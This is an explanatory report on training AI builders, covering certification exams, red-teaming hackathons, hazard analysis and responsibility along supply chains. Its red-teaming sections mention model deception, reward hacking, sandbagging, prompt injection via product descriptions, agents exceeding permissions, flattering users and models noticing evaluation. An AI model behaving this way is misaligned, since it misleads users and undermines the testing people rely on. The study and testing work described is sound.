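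Practical tests can come closer to demonstrating ability. Candidates for Google Cloud's *Professional Agentic Architect* certification must pass a multiple-choice exam and then show in hands-on labs that they can do the work. An examiner could, for example, give them a help-desk agent with a faulty refund limit and see whether they fix it. Such labs cost more to build than written questions and work best for faults the examiner planted, but an employer hiring an engineer would learn more from them.

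### A risk practitioner's objection

In *A Practitioner's Perspective*, Gallaher argues that the AIGP exam rewards procedure over sound decisions about risk. Gallaher, a consultant who advises company boards on security, failed the exam twice. The paper comes from the FAIR Institute, which promotes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method of expressing risk in monetary terms. Gallaher co-chairs the institute's Atlanta chapter and wants the IAPP to adopt the method. The argument may still be right, but the paper is one person's account and has no data on how certified people perform at work.

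The best evidence in the paper is a practice question. A team discovers during testing that its system is biased against a demographic group, but the bias is within limits the project had already agreed. The two plausible answers are to extend the project while investigating the cause, or to form a committee of stakeholders to reassess the model and the limits before going further. Gallaher believes companies would choose to go ahead 99% of the time, and calls the committee, which was apparently the correct answer, "utopian".

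Gallaher has a point, because a carefully set limit has little purpose if the team reopens the question whenever a result falls within it. Gallaher also warns that delay may lead frustrated departments to start using AI without telling the people responsible for governance. But a result within the limit can conceal a serious problem. RefundCheck's overall gap of four points met the retailer's five-point limit, while customers with imperfect English who dictated their requests were 20 points behind. The people who chose the limit had not considered that group, which is a good reason to reconsider the limit. The retailer could also send dictated requests to an employee and launch the agent for everybody else. This is better than either answer in the practice question, but the format gave candidates no way to propose it.

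Gallaher's larger complaint is about ratings such as "high", "medium" and "low". Gallaher blames the exam's reliance on ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, although it also allows numerical methods. FAIR defines risk as the size of a loss multiplied by how often it occurs. Gallaher argues that this makes the "best" answer more objective, because the best safeguard is the one that reduces the expected loss most for its cost.

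The retailer can try this method on the 400 extra wrongful refusals a month that a four-point gap would cause. If the average refund is $60, customers lose $24,000 a month. Suppose that only eight of them complain, and that each complaint costs the company $150 to handle. The company's own loss is

8 × $150 = $1,200 a month

The calculation is more informative than the word "medium" because it shows how many people the problem affects, and anyone can challenge its assumptions. But the result depends on whose losses the retailer counts. The risk to the company is small because most customers don't complain, and the company also keeps the $24,000 it should have refunded.

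Gallaher gives a similar example, in which a hiring system is biased but the employer's financial exposure may be limited because applicants are unlikely to find out or be able to sue. Gallaher says that a governance committee should consider harm to individuals as well as the company's losses, and that neither approach ignores harm to individuals. Even so, a method that gives a lower risk figure when victims don't know they were harmed is a poor guide to safety unless the committee adds their losses to the total. At the retailer, that would raise the figure from $1,200 to more than $25,000 a month, which might well justify paying an employee to check the refusals.

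Some of the other complaints are about fairness to candidates. Gallaher failed after consistently scoring over 85% on practice tests, and the IAPP did not explain which answers were wrong or why. Examiners have a good reason for secrecy, since candidates could share the answers and the questions would stop measuring anything. But candidates who don't know why they failed can learn little except to guess what the examiners prefer. Before the second attempt, Gallaher concluded that the mistake had been to choose practical answers over utopian ones. A candidate who passes this way can recognise the committee option in an exam but may not choose it at work.

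## Red-teaming courses and hackathons

Red teaming, or boundary testing, means trying to make a system break its rules or produce harm, in order to find its weaknesses. Unlike an exam candidate, who chooses among answers somebody else has written, a red teamer gets a working system and has to find out what is wrong with it.

Red-teaming comes from the military and from computer security, where red teams examine an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. With generative AI, it often means typing prompts into a model and collecting the bad answers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes this change based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. One security specialist told the researchers that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine scanning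 that should happen before any release.

Builders can try red teaming at a hackathon, often without writing any code. They learn mainly from a short workshop, the contest rules and the judges' feedback, so the rules matter a lot.

### From brief to prize

An organiser picks a system and writes a brief, which usually lists the harms to look for. Participants get access to the system, often through a web page that logs their messages, and submit what they find. Judges or software decide which submissions succeed, and the best participants win prizes. The developer may then use the results to fix the system.

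The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each participant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. Michigan Public (2023) described a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50.

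Points and time limits strongly affect what people look for. Suppose the online retailer holds a one-hour contest on its help-desk agent. A rude reply earns 10 points and takes about five minutes to find, while a refund to a stranger's account earns 50 points and takes the whole hour. A participant who spends the hour on rude replies earns 120 points, so anyone who wants to win will ignore the more serious fault. Nobody will look for unfair refusals either, because showing a pattern would take hundreds of requests.

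*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and found that crowds with little time typically concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Harms that take longer to expose may therefore have gone untested. The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile operators' association GSMA, also favour speed. Two of three judges must approve each success, the participant with the most successes wins, and if a tie persists, whoever finished first wins. The vote protects participants from one judge's eccentric idea of harm, but the ranking counts a trivial success as much as a serious one.

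### When one bad answer is not enough

DEF CON's organisers changed the task in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the second event "less flashy and more procedural". The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful requests and replies. Participants had to show that OLMo's model card was wrong or incomplete. *To Err is AI* (2024), by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, who helped run the event, describes three criteria: whether a problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation.

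Under the last criterion, a single bad answer may show nothing. Suppose a card states that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One answer to such a question doesn't contradict the card, which allows for up to five in every 100. But if the model answers 20 of 200, the card is probably wrong, because a model that refused 95% would answer at least that many less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the participant didn't pick the questions because the model had already answered them. The organisers' software recorded every prompt, which made it harder for participants to report only the failures.

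People from computer security, where one working attack counts as a finding, disliked this at first, so the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants soon realised they could mass-produce the $50 examples, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. Both the initial rejections and the later change frustrated one security engineer, who nevertheless kept talking to the judges and learned to demonstrate systematic flaws. The engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of the $7,400 the event paid out.

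The winner of the prize for best single submission, who wrote an account for CSET, also learned from the organisers. The winner did not understand at first how a flaw differed from a vulnerability, but realised after talking to an organiser that the task was to attack the model card more than the model. The winning report showed that OLMo gave legal advice and would summarise a Nevada bill that does not exist. The judges had asked for 20 different prompts before they would consider the higher bounty. This was better teaching than many courses offer, because an expert read each learner's work and explained what evidence was missing. It was also labour-intensive, since the panel had 200 reports to review in two days.

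The judges also began to require submissions in English because they had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. As a result, failures in Korean no longer counted. In a Singapore challenge later that year, more than 350 people across nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that existing red teaming focused mostly on the West.

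### Different briefs, different findings

Companies add their own concerns to the briefs they give red-teamers. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes a hackathon in which more than 100 employees tested the business-software company's chat model over several weeks. The brief suggested seven kinds of failure to look for, including leaks of customer data, false statements, inefficient code and disparaging remarks about Salesforce. Few people outside the company would call the last of these a safety problem, but Salesforce employees had a reason to look for it.

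Salesforce's participants judged whether their own attacks had succeeded, and a live leaderboard showed who had the most successes. Self-reporting is quick, but competitors have an obvious reason to overcount their successes. The company partly made up for this by reviewing the conversations afterwards and giving separate prizes for the most interesting attacks. Employees could also take part anonymously, and most of the unconventional attacks came from those who did, perhaps because people experiment more freely when their manager can't see what they're doing.

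In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and attracted over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The brief listed deception, misuse of tools, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming* gives the judging criteria as severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, so a severe but familiar failure would lose marks.

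Participants at the Open Safeguard Hackathon, a one-day event in San Francisco in December 2025, worked mainly on defences. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes how they tested safety models, which help online services detect harmful content. One team built an assistant for staff who handle appeals against moderation decisions. Another tested how well a model handled non-English policies and prompts, for use in humanitarian aid. A contest that paid only for successful attacks would not have rewarded the appeals assistant, although a wrongly blocked user might value it more than the discovery of another jailbreak.

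| Event | Participants | Target and scope | Judging | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023: AI Village, SeedAI, Humane Intelligence; White House support | 2,244 people at the convention | Eight models; 21 set topics | Points for each task | Open dataset and public report |
| DEF CON 2024: AI Village, with the Allen Institute for AI | 495 people at the convention | OLMo and WildGuard; anything that contradicts the model card | Panel including the developer; cash bounties | Changes to the model card |
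| Salesforce's internal hackathon | More than 100 employees | xGen chat model; seven suggested kinds of failure | Self-reported success; prizes for number and interest | Data for safety training; a better attack detector |
| OpenAI's challenge on Kaggle, 2025 | More than 600 teams | gpt-oss-20b; new vulnerabilities | Expert panel | Workshop where winners presented |
| Open Safeguard Hackathon, 2025: ROOST, Hugging Face, OpenAI | 75 people from companies, universities and nonprofits | Safety models; policies, testing and applications | Usage credits for selected participants | Projects shared online |
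| Apart Research's Global South hackathon, June 2026 | Teams in Africa, Asia and Latin America | Teams' own topics, from technical safety to governance | Judges read written reports | 216 reports |

Apart Research's event is the least like a contest scored by successful attacks. A team could study a policy, build a test or investigate a model, as long as it could explain the work in writing. This lets teams work on unfamiliar risks, but favours people who can write a research report in a weekend.

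### Newer events test agents

Organisers of recent events have focused more on agents. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 specific harmful behaviours, and 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

DEF CON's program for August 2026 included a contest and a new poster track on attacks against agents, according to AI Village's *Events*. The 34 projects that AI Village accepted covered malicious instructions in product descriptions, agents that exceed their permissions in online commerce, and ways to detect attacks as they happen. Some researchers studied how carefully people review an agent's actions before approving them. That subject is relevant to the retailer, whose agent needs human approval for large refunds, because an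 employee who approves everything adds no protection.

Presenters at these poster sessions had to defend their work to visitors, who could ask about things a leaderboard doesn't measure, such as how likely an attack is in practice and whether a proposed defence would block honest customers.

### What a deadline and a demo reward

Two interns at Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people found start-ups, organised a 12-hour hackathon with BlueDot Impact. In their retrospective, Prince and Josh explain that each project had to contribute to AI safety and be "venture-scalable", meaning it could grow fast enough to attract venture capital. More than 160 people registered. The organisers interviewed the most promising for signs that they would make good founders, aiming for about 30 participants. A dozen teams competed for £2,000. The organisers called the subject AI "security" because they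 thought this would appeal to more people than "safety".

They defend the commercial requirement by arguing that impact depends on scale as well as good intentions. Start-ups can raise large sums and grow faster than charities that depend on donors, and the field needs more organisations to employ the people who want to work in it. A product is also more likely than a research report to reach a company like the retailer.

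But the requirement excludes problems that no customer will pay to solve. The retailer might buy a filter for prompt injection, because fraud costs it money. It has less reason to buy a tool that finds wrongly refused refunds, since it keeps that money. Prince and Josh concede that it is tough to keep a company's profit motive in line with safety. A participant could learn from their event which safety problems can support a business without learning how serious the others are.

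The organisers thought that hackathons much longer than 12 hours brought diminishing returns, and that their limit left enough time to make progress but not to polish a demo. They judged only a project's core functions and told teams to show live code, although they later wished they had made this clearer. Without such a rule, a team might sensibly spend its last three hours on an attractive screen. Even with the rule, a demo shows a system working once in front of judges, which doesn't establish that a safeguard will work when somebody is trying to defeat it.

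Yixiong, who helped run a safety track at a large student hackathon at Georgia Tech, reports complaints that talks and workshops took time away from projects. About 30 of the roughly 350 people at the hackathon attended each session. Sixteen teams entered the safety track, but only six submitted solid, relevant work. Many of the others seem to have entered because teams could choose as many tracks as they liked. Yixiong advises organisers to hold workshops before building starts and to provide example projects and starter code. This is good advice, since students who have to learn what a safety evaluation is and build one in the same weekend will probably choose whatever they already know how to code.

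### Who decides which risks count

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) questions OpenAI's decision to ask for new vulnerabilities, which put less emphasis on familiar harms such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Weedon, who used to lead red teaming at the games company Niantic, argues it is unclear which problems OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them.

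Novelty is a poor guide for a builder with a product to protect. Prompt injection would score low on novelty, but it is still one of the first things the retailer should test. OpenAI can reasonably defend rewarding novelty, because it doesn't need to pay thousands of people to rediscover known faults, and outsiders are most useful where its own staff have run out of ideas. Weedon also welcomes the move beyond content moderation.

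Weedon also wants OpenAI to explain which findings it prioritised, why, and whether they led to changes or just documentation. This request is reasonable, particularly for a model that people can download, because OpenAI can't add safeguards to copies already in use. ndurner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest ended with a workshop where winners presented their work. Other researchers can learn from these presentations, but a company that runs gpt-oss also needs to know which weaknesses remain.

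A list of harms can narrow the search even when participants are free to go beyond it. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people "often lean back on that list" and reproduce the problems it names. The 2024 exercise at DEF CON suggests that a more open brief is not enough to fix this. Participants could challenge almost anything on OLMo's model card, whose claims were deliberately ambitious, yet most tried to get past the model's guardrails, as hackers usually do. Help-desk workers given the same brief would probably have reported different problems.

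Singh and colleagues make the more basic objection that the public usually gets to test a system only after a company has built it. If the retailer invited customers to a hackathon, they could show that the agent misunderstands their accents, but they would have no opportunity to say that they'd prefer an ordinary returns form. Traditional red teams sometimes raise such questions earlier through a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. The retailer could hold one with customers and help-desk staff in an afternoon, before it wrote any code.

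### Security theater, and what events have fixed

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and regulators who treat red teaming as an answer to every risk come close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. All six exercises they studied found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. That alone is weak evidence of security theater, because a developer may fix a problem and then release the model safely. But outsiders often could not tell whether this had happened, because developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases and often gave few details of their fixes. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) similarly complains that developers present red teaming as proof of responsibility while the public knows very little about how they do it.

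Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red teaming and similar tests. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private information. The researchers think the first kind gets too much attention. That criticism is fair when participants spend a weekend provoking rude replies while the agent can still pay a thief. But the retailer shouldn't ignore a gap in refund approvals just because people would disagree about how large a gap is unfair.

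The same paper contains a strong argument for red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues want developers to keep doing it alongside other tests, and they list questions to settle in advance, including how much risk is acceptable, who will make the fixes and how to tell whether they worked.

Some events have led to specific changes. After DEF CON 2024, OLMo's model card warned that the model might accidentally give professional advice and should not replace a qualified professional. This is a modest fix, since the model could presumably still give made-up legal information to someone who hadn't read the card. The judges also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than intended, which testing either model alone would not have revealed. When WildGuard detected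 a problem, the system asked OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of guaranteeing a refusal.

Salesforce used its employees' prompts to train several models for safety and to improve its prompt injection detector. It also checked whether the model refused harmless requests, because a developer can easily make a model look safer by making it less useful. The company's main lesson was to have software ready to analyse the results, since a slow analysis may describe a model that the developers have already replaced.

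Builders can often fix a problem without changing the model. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the solution is often to repair the connection between the model and the system around it. If a hackathon showed that the retailer's agent would pay a stranger, the engineers could not retrain the vendor's model, but they could add a check on the bank account the same day. But somebody has to pass the finding to the right engineers, which doesn't always happen. Another tester, who had worked on a developer's red-teaming exercise, never found out whether the developer had changed anything as a result.

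### Whom the events bring in

Public events reach people whom AI companies rarely hire. Community college students took part in the 2023 contest at DEF CON, and one participant said many peers planned to work on generative AI when they returned to college. A participant from a small town in India asked a model about the town and got only a generic answer, a gap that testers in California would be unlikely to notice. Some Salesforce employees had never attacked an AI model before, and a few of the winners came from policy and communications.

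Another student at DEF CON valued the chance to influence the technology but suspected that companies were "just harvesting data" from the communities they invited. Both views can be right, since the event gave students experience and developers thousands of useful conversations for little money.

Beginners may also need more preparation than a contest provides. A participant in a similar event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, thought most people there had almost no relevant skills and compared the program to feeding caviar to a baby. Yixiong estimated that at Georgia Tech's 350-person hackathon, about 100 people had some contact with the safety material and about 20 engaged with it more seriously. Twenty is a respectable number for a volunteer group, but a small share of the participants.

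### What a passed test can show

If a red team gets a retailer's AI agent to pay a stranger, the retailer knows that the agent can do this, but it learns much less from a failed attempt. One practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues compared red teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result is fairly reliable but a negative one leaves room for doubt. The computer-security researcher James Anderson wrote in 1972 that when a team of attackers fails, the security of the system is unknown.

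Ordinary testing can put a limit on that doubt. Suppose the retailer tests a random sample of *n* normal requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 300 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, which still allows up to 100 failures a month if the agent handles 10,000 requests. The formula also requires a random sample, and red teams choose their prompts deliberately. So if fifty hackers find nothing in a weekend, their result doesn't establish even a 1% limit for ordinary customers.

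Success rates from contests are easy to misread. Gray Swan's challenge recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The participants were trying to cause harm and had a month to practise, so this is not the rate at which agents misbehave in normal conversations. Attackers can also usually try again, so a low success rate per attempt does not mean that they will nearly always fail. If each attempt independently had this chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, though real attempts are not independent.

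Journalists drew different conclusions from the 2023 event at DEF CON. CyberScoop wrote that it exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, whereas ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that chatbots were rather hard to trick. The data can't easily settle this disagreement. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. The dataset does not label answers by company, so a builder can't use it to choose a safer product.

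The summary's most useful finding for builders is that when users mention their preferences or personal details, as they often do, a model may give the answer they seem to want instead of the correct one. At the retailer, the agent might wrongly agree with a customer who writes that she is sure she has 60 days to return a coat. A hackathon for attackers could easily miss this because she isn't attacking anything. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of practitioners, likewise found that their idea of risk tends to overlook the context and the particular user.

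*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) warns that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark applies the same tests to different systems so that people can compare them, while a red team looks for failures that nobody has thought to put in a benchmark. A good result on either applies only to the system as tested, and may no longer hold if the retailer later raises the agent's refund limit or the vendor updates the model.

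Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models often consider that they may be under evaluation.

The retailer can still get lasting value from a hackathon by turning each successful attack into a permanent test. Its engineers would run all of these tests before every release to check that known faults have not come back. They would also need to invite new people from time to time, preferably including someone from the help desk, to look for undiscovered faults.

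## What the programs leave out

Permanent tests can make the retailer's agent safer to run, but using them assumes that the retailer should have an agent. Most builder training makes the same assumption. It also tends to neglect people who never use the product, dangers that arise only when working parts interact, and the question of who must act when several companies built the product together.

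### Deciding not to build or deploy

A few programs do raise the question of whether to build a system. The fairness checklist begins with it. AWS expects exam candidates to recognise jobs for which AI is the wrong tool, but it is harder to teach people to reject a system that would work well.

The retailer's head of sales might want the agent to predict which customers will give up after one refusal, and to refuse only those customers. The model could predict equally well for every group, stay polite and resist every attack, but making it more accurate would make it worse for customers. *Oh No, Not Another Trolley!* (Williams, Smarr and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of computing undergraduates' long written answers to ethical scenarios, argues that some systems may be unethical whether or not they are fair.

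Labs and exams have little room for the conclusion that an application should not be built. A lab ends with a working application, so a learner who decides that nobody should build it has nothing to submit. An examiner would have to defend "don't build it" as the one right answer, and reasonable people would often disagree. *ai between ethicswashing and ethics*, an essay by a Stanford AI ethics teacher, quotes a student who takes many prototyping classes and says, "often I wonder whether I should build something". The teacher hopes that ethics courses can equip such students to change technology for the better, but also wonders what the courses do for people who will have no recourse at work.

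Builders often don't make the decisions that lead to harm. Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) point out in *You Can't Sit With Us* that executives, salespeople or marketing staff often make them, and may not even tell the engineers what the product is for. One of their examples is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907. A Royal Commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper and others, but a later review of the organisation found that confusing contracts had left the engineers in an impossible position. Raji and colleagues conclude that responsibility in such disasters usually lies somewhere between the individual and the bureaucracy.

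Even specialists may lack the power to stop a product. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess, manage or research the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Some said that the team assessing a system could not act on its findings, and that teams could choose whether to have an ethics review. A program manager described teams struggling to decide "What's fair enough?" and worried about liability if the answer was wrong.

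Programs can still teach part of this, because a decision not to deploy can be partial. The retailer could let its agent answer questions and draft refunds while an employee approves every payment. It could also write a stopping rule before launch, under which the head of customer service turns off automatic refunds if the agent wrongly refuses more than 5% of valid dictated requests in any month. An instructor can check whether a learner's rule includes a figure, a date and a person with the authority to act. Learners would still need to discuss whether 5% is the right figure and whether the agent should exist.

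### People who are not customers

Suppose a customer writes that her parcel never arrived. The agent refunds her and records the parcel as lost by the courier, and the courier firm disciplines drivers who lose too many. If the agent handles 1,000 such claims a month and 3% are false, 30 delivered parcels go on drivers' records as lost. The customers are happy, and the drivers never write to the help desk, so the drivers don't appear in its logs, its satisfaction scores or the test of refund approvals.

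Madaio and colleagues interviewed responsible-AI educators and practitioners, who wanted training on how to work with people like these drivers, such as how to build a relationship with a community group and listen to it. They said typical courses don't cover this. Courses that do include outsiders mostly treat them as testers or research subjects who can find problems with a product, which leaves little room for objections to the product itself. Learning from users is similarly biased, because a company hears most from its largest or best-paying customers. One product manager first encountered responsible AI through artists' protests against Lensa, an app that makes AI portraits, and had a relative in the field who spoke out. Builders without such a relative might have missed the issue.

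Consulting people with the relevant knowledge is difficult in large part because of the work involved. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that these people usually aren't on the team, so somebody has to find them, explain the project and help them think through its risks. A five-minute video can't do any of this, but it could teach builders to trace each of the agent's outputs to whoever acts on it. At the retailer, this would lead from the "lost" label to the courier firm and then to its drivers. Before settling the design, the team could pay several drivers for an afternoon and ask how a false record affects them. The drivers might suggest checking the delivery photograph first, or want a way to contest the label. The team should then tell them what it changed.

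Some university teachers have tried to make this a standard part of technical courses. For *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education*, Zhang, Suresh and Netter interviewed 14 instructors about an approach in which students examine how a system affects different groups and design it with those groups' needs and values in mind. This is a good start, but students may be wrong about what a driver wants, and only a driver can correct them.

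Social scientists have long experience of this kind of work, but engineers seldom study alongside them. Raji and colleagues examined 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities. Computer science departments taught 83 of them, and computer science, engineering and mathematics departments together taught about 44%. Humanities and social science departments, which the researchers defined to include law, business and information science, taught about 52%. Explicitly interdisciplinary departments taught only four courses. At the University of California, Berkeley, the law school, the information school and the computer science and history departments each had AI ethics courses.

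Reading lists in computer science often included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while those in the humanities and social sciences favoured books such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. Few lists on either side included the other's books. Raji and colleagues found only one course that explicitly mentioned differences in method between disciplines, and none that discussed its own discipline's limits. However, they could read the full syllabus for only 84 courses, and a lecturer may discuss such limits without listing them in the syllabus.

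Their main worry is the "ethical unicorn", an engineer with a little training in social science who is expected to solve ethical problems alone. Adding a sociology lecture to an engineering course could encourage that expectation. Joint projects across disciplines might work better, but they are uncommon even in newer programs. Of the 36 health AI programs that Giancotti and colleagues studied in 2026, 18 included team projects or mentored research, but only five explicitly used them to bring clinical and technical people together.

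### Hazards that no single part causes

Suppose a customer returns a coat one morning and the retailer's AI agent orders a refund. The payment company issues it, but the retailer's records don't show it until midnight. When the customer asks that afternoon where her money is, the agent sees a return with no refund and pays her again. A team could test each part thoroughly and never find the fault, because the agent read the records correctly, the payment company followed its instructions, and the records updated on schedule.

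Safety engineers have methods for such cases. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step technique developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and used in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space program. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, whether or not any part has broken.

The team begins with losses that people want to avoid. The retailer doesn't want to lose money, customers don't want to go without refunds they are owed, and drivers don't want to lose pay. The team then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the system pays more than it owes.

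Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back. The agent orders payments and learns the result from the nightly records. An employee approves refunds above the agent's limit after reading the agent's summary. A manager sets the limit and sees a monthly total. The drawing already shows that the agent gets its information hours late and that the employee depends on the agent for the facts.

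In the third step, the team takes each command and considers how it could be unsafe. For the command to pay a refund, the possibilities include these:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A customer has returned a faulty coat, but the agent leaves the request open |
| The agent gives it in the wrong circumstances | The retailer has already refunded the coat |
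| The agent gives it at the wrong time | The warehouse hasn't yet confirmed the return |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The connection is slow, so the agent keeps resending the order and several payments go through |

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe command could occur. The agent issues the second refund because it relies on old information. The team can therefore require either that the payment system reject a second refund for the same item or that the records show pending refunds immediately. Engineers can build and test either one.

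An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), goes through a system part by part or step by step. The team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and, in the usual version, how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number. If misheard dictation scores 5, 6 and 7, its priority number is 210, so the team would deal with it before a failure with a priority number of 80. This is useful for ranking known faults, but the double refund might never be listed because no part failed.

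Rismani and colleagues explained FMEA to their 30 interviewees using a car tire and STPA using a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes each, then discussed each method for about ten minutes. The interviewees liked how structured the methods were, and many liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. But they expected the control structure to be hard to draw. One researcher said it was very difficult to get machine-learning teams to write down a model of their whole system. Others wondered where to draw the boundary, especially for a general-purpose model with many uses, and an ethicist warned that a diagram would reduce social life to inadequate proxies.

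The study is good evidence of interest in these methods, but not of their effect. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, none had expertise in safety engineering, and they ran out of time to comment properly on the last step of STPA. Rismani and colleagues also cite an eight-person study that concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. STPA also wouldn't settle whether a system should be built. Rismani and colleagues say it could make a system that classifies people by gender only marginally safer, and wouldn't address objections to automating that judgement.

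An exam can test whether someone remembers the four steps, but drawing a particular product with colleagues who each understand a different part of it is harder and requires a workshop. Companies can run these workshops on a large scale, as Microsoft did with threat modelling for agents. Threat modelling is closely related to STPA, and adding a drawing of late or missing information might not take much longer.

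### Responsibility along the supply chain

A vendor trained the model behind the retailer's agent, a consulting firm connected it to the order system, the retailer set the refund policy, and a payment company moves the money. If the agent pays a thief with a stolen password, each organisation has a plausible excuse. The model's assessment of the request was correct, the consultants built what the contract described, the retailer assumed somebody checked bank accounts, and the payment company paid the account it was given. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

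For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people across four continents who build AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job, almost always outside their own team.

An academic who developed a general method for optimising models said his only concerns about the project's possible uses were the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another person compared the work to building pipe-making equipment that a customer then used for gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who put the service into use.

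People closer to the final product saw more of its effects but could still ignore some of them. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality services for defence clients was glad that program managers stood between engineers and users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried about the company's dependence on Facebook's headsets and said the company checked who its customers were.

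Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Nobody could build a large system if they had to understand all of it, but modularity also divides up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible. The engineer with the translation demo may not know who will use it, and the client may not know which languages the engineer tested. The interviews can't show how developers behaved at work, but this explanation doesn't require them to be callous. Widder and Nafus found that developers had no trouble thinking about harm once they stepped outside their role as software engineers.

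Checklists and model cards often assume that one person can see the whole product. This is a serious problem, because someone who can't answer a question about end users may reasonably mark it as not applicable. Widder and Nafus prefer Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which people start from what they know and from their relationships with others who work on the system. A translation engineer, for example, can't foresee every use, but he can tell clients if he hasn't tested for bias and ask what they plan to do with the output.

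Better communication will not reveal every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using a system may not know about a danger. The supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, may not know it created the danger, or may have made a part that becomes dangerous only in combination with another. A vendor's course can't easily teach this third kind of danger, which may come from how its product interacts with another company's. Vendors don't ignore integration, which has the largest share of Anthropic's Professional exam, but their exams can't cover every other company's payment system.

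*What's my role?* (2024) proposes a more systematic approach for safety-critical AI: modelling during development which person or organisation has which responsibility. The retailer could turn this into a training exercise by inviting the vendor, the consultants and the payment company to go through a single refund together. For each check, they would write down who performs it and who finds out if it fails. They would probably find that nobody is responsible for the check on the bank account. An engineer taking a course alone could do the same exercise only by guessing what the other companies do.

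### A false tip to the police

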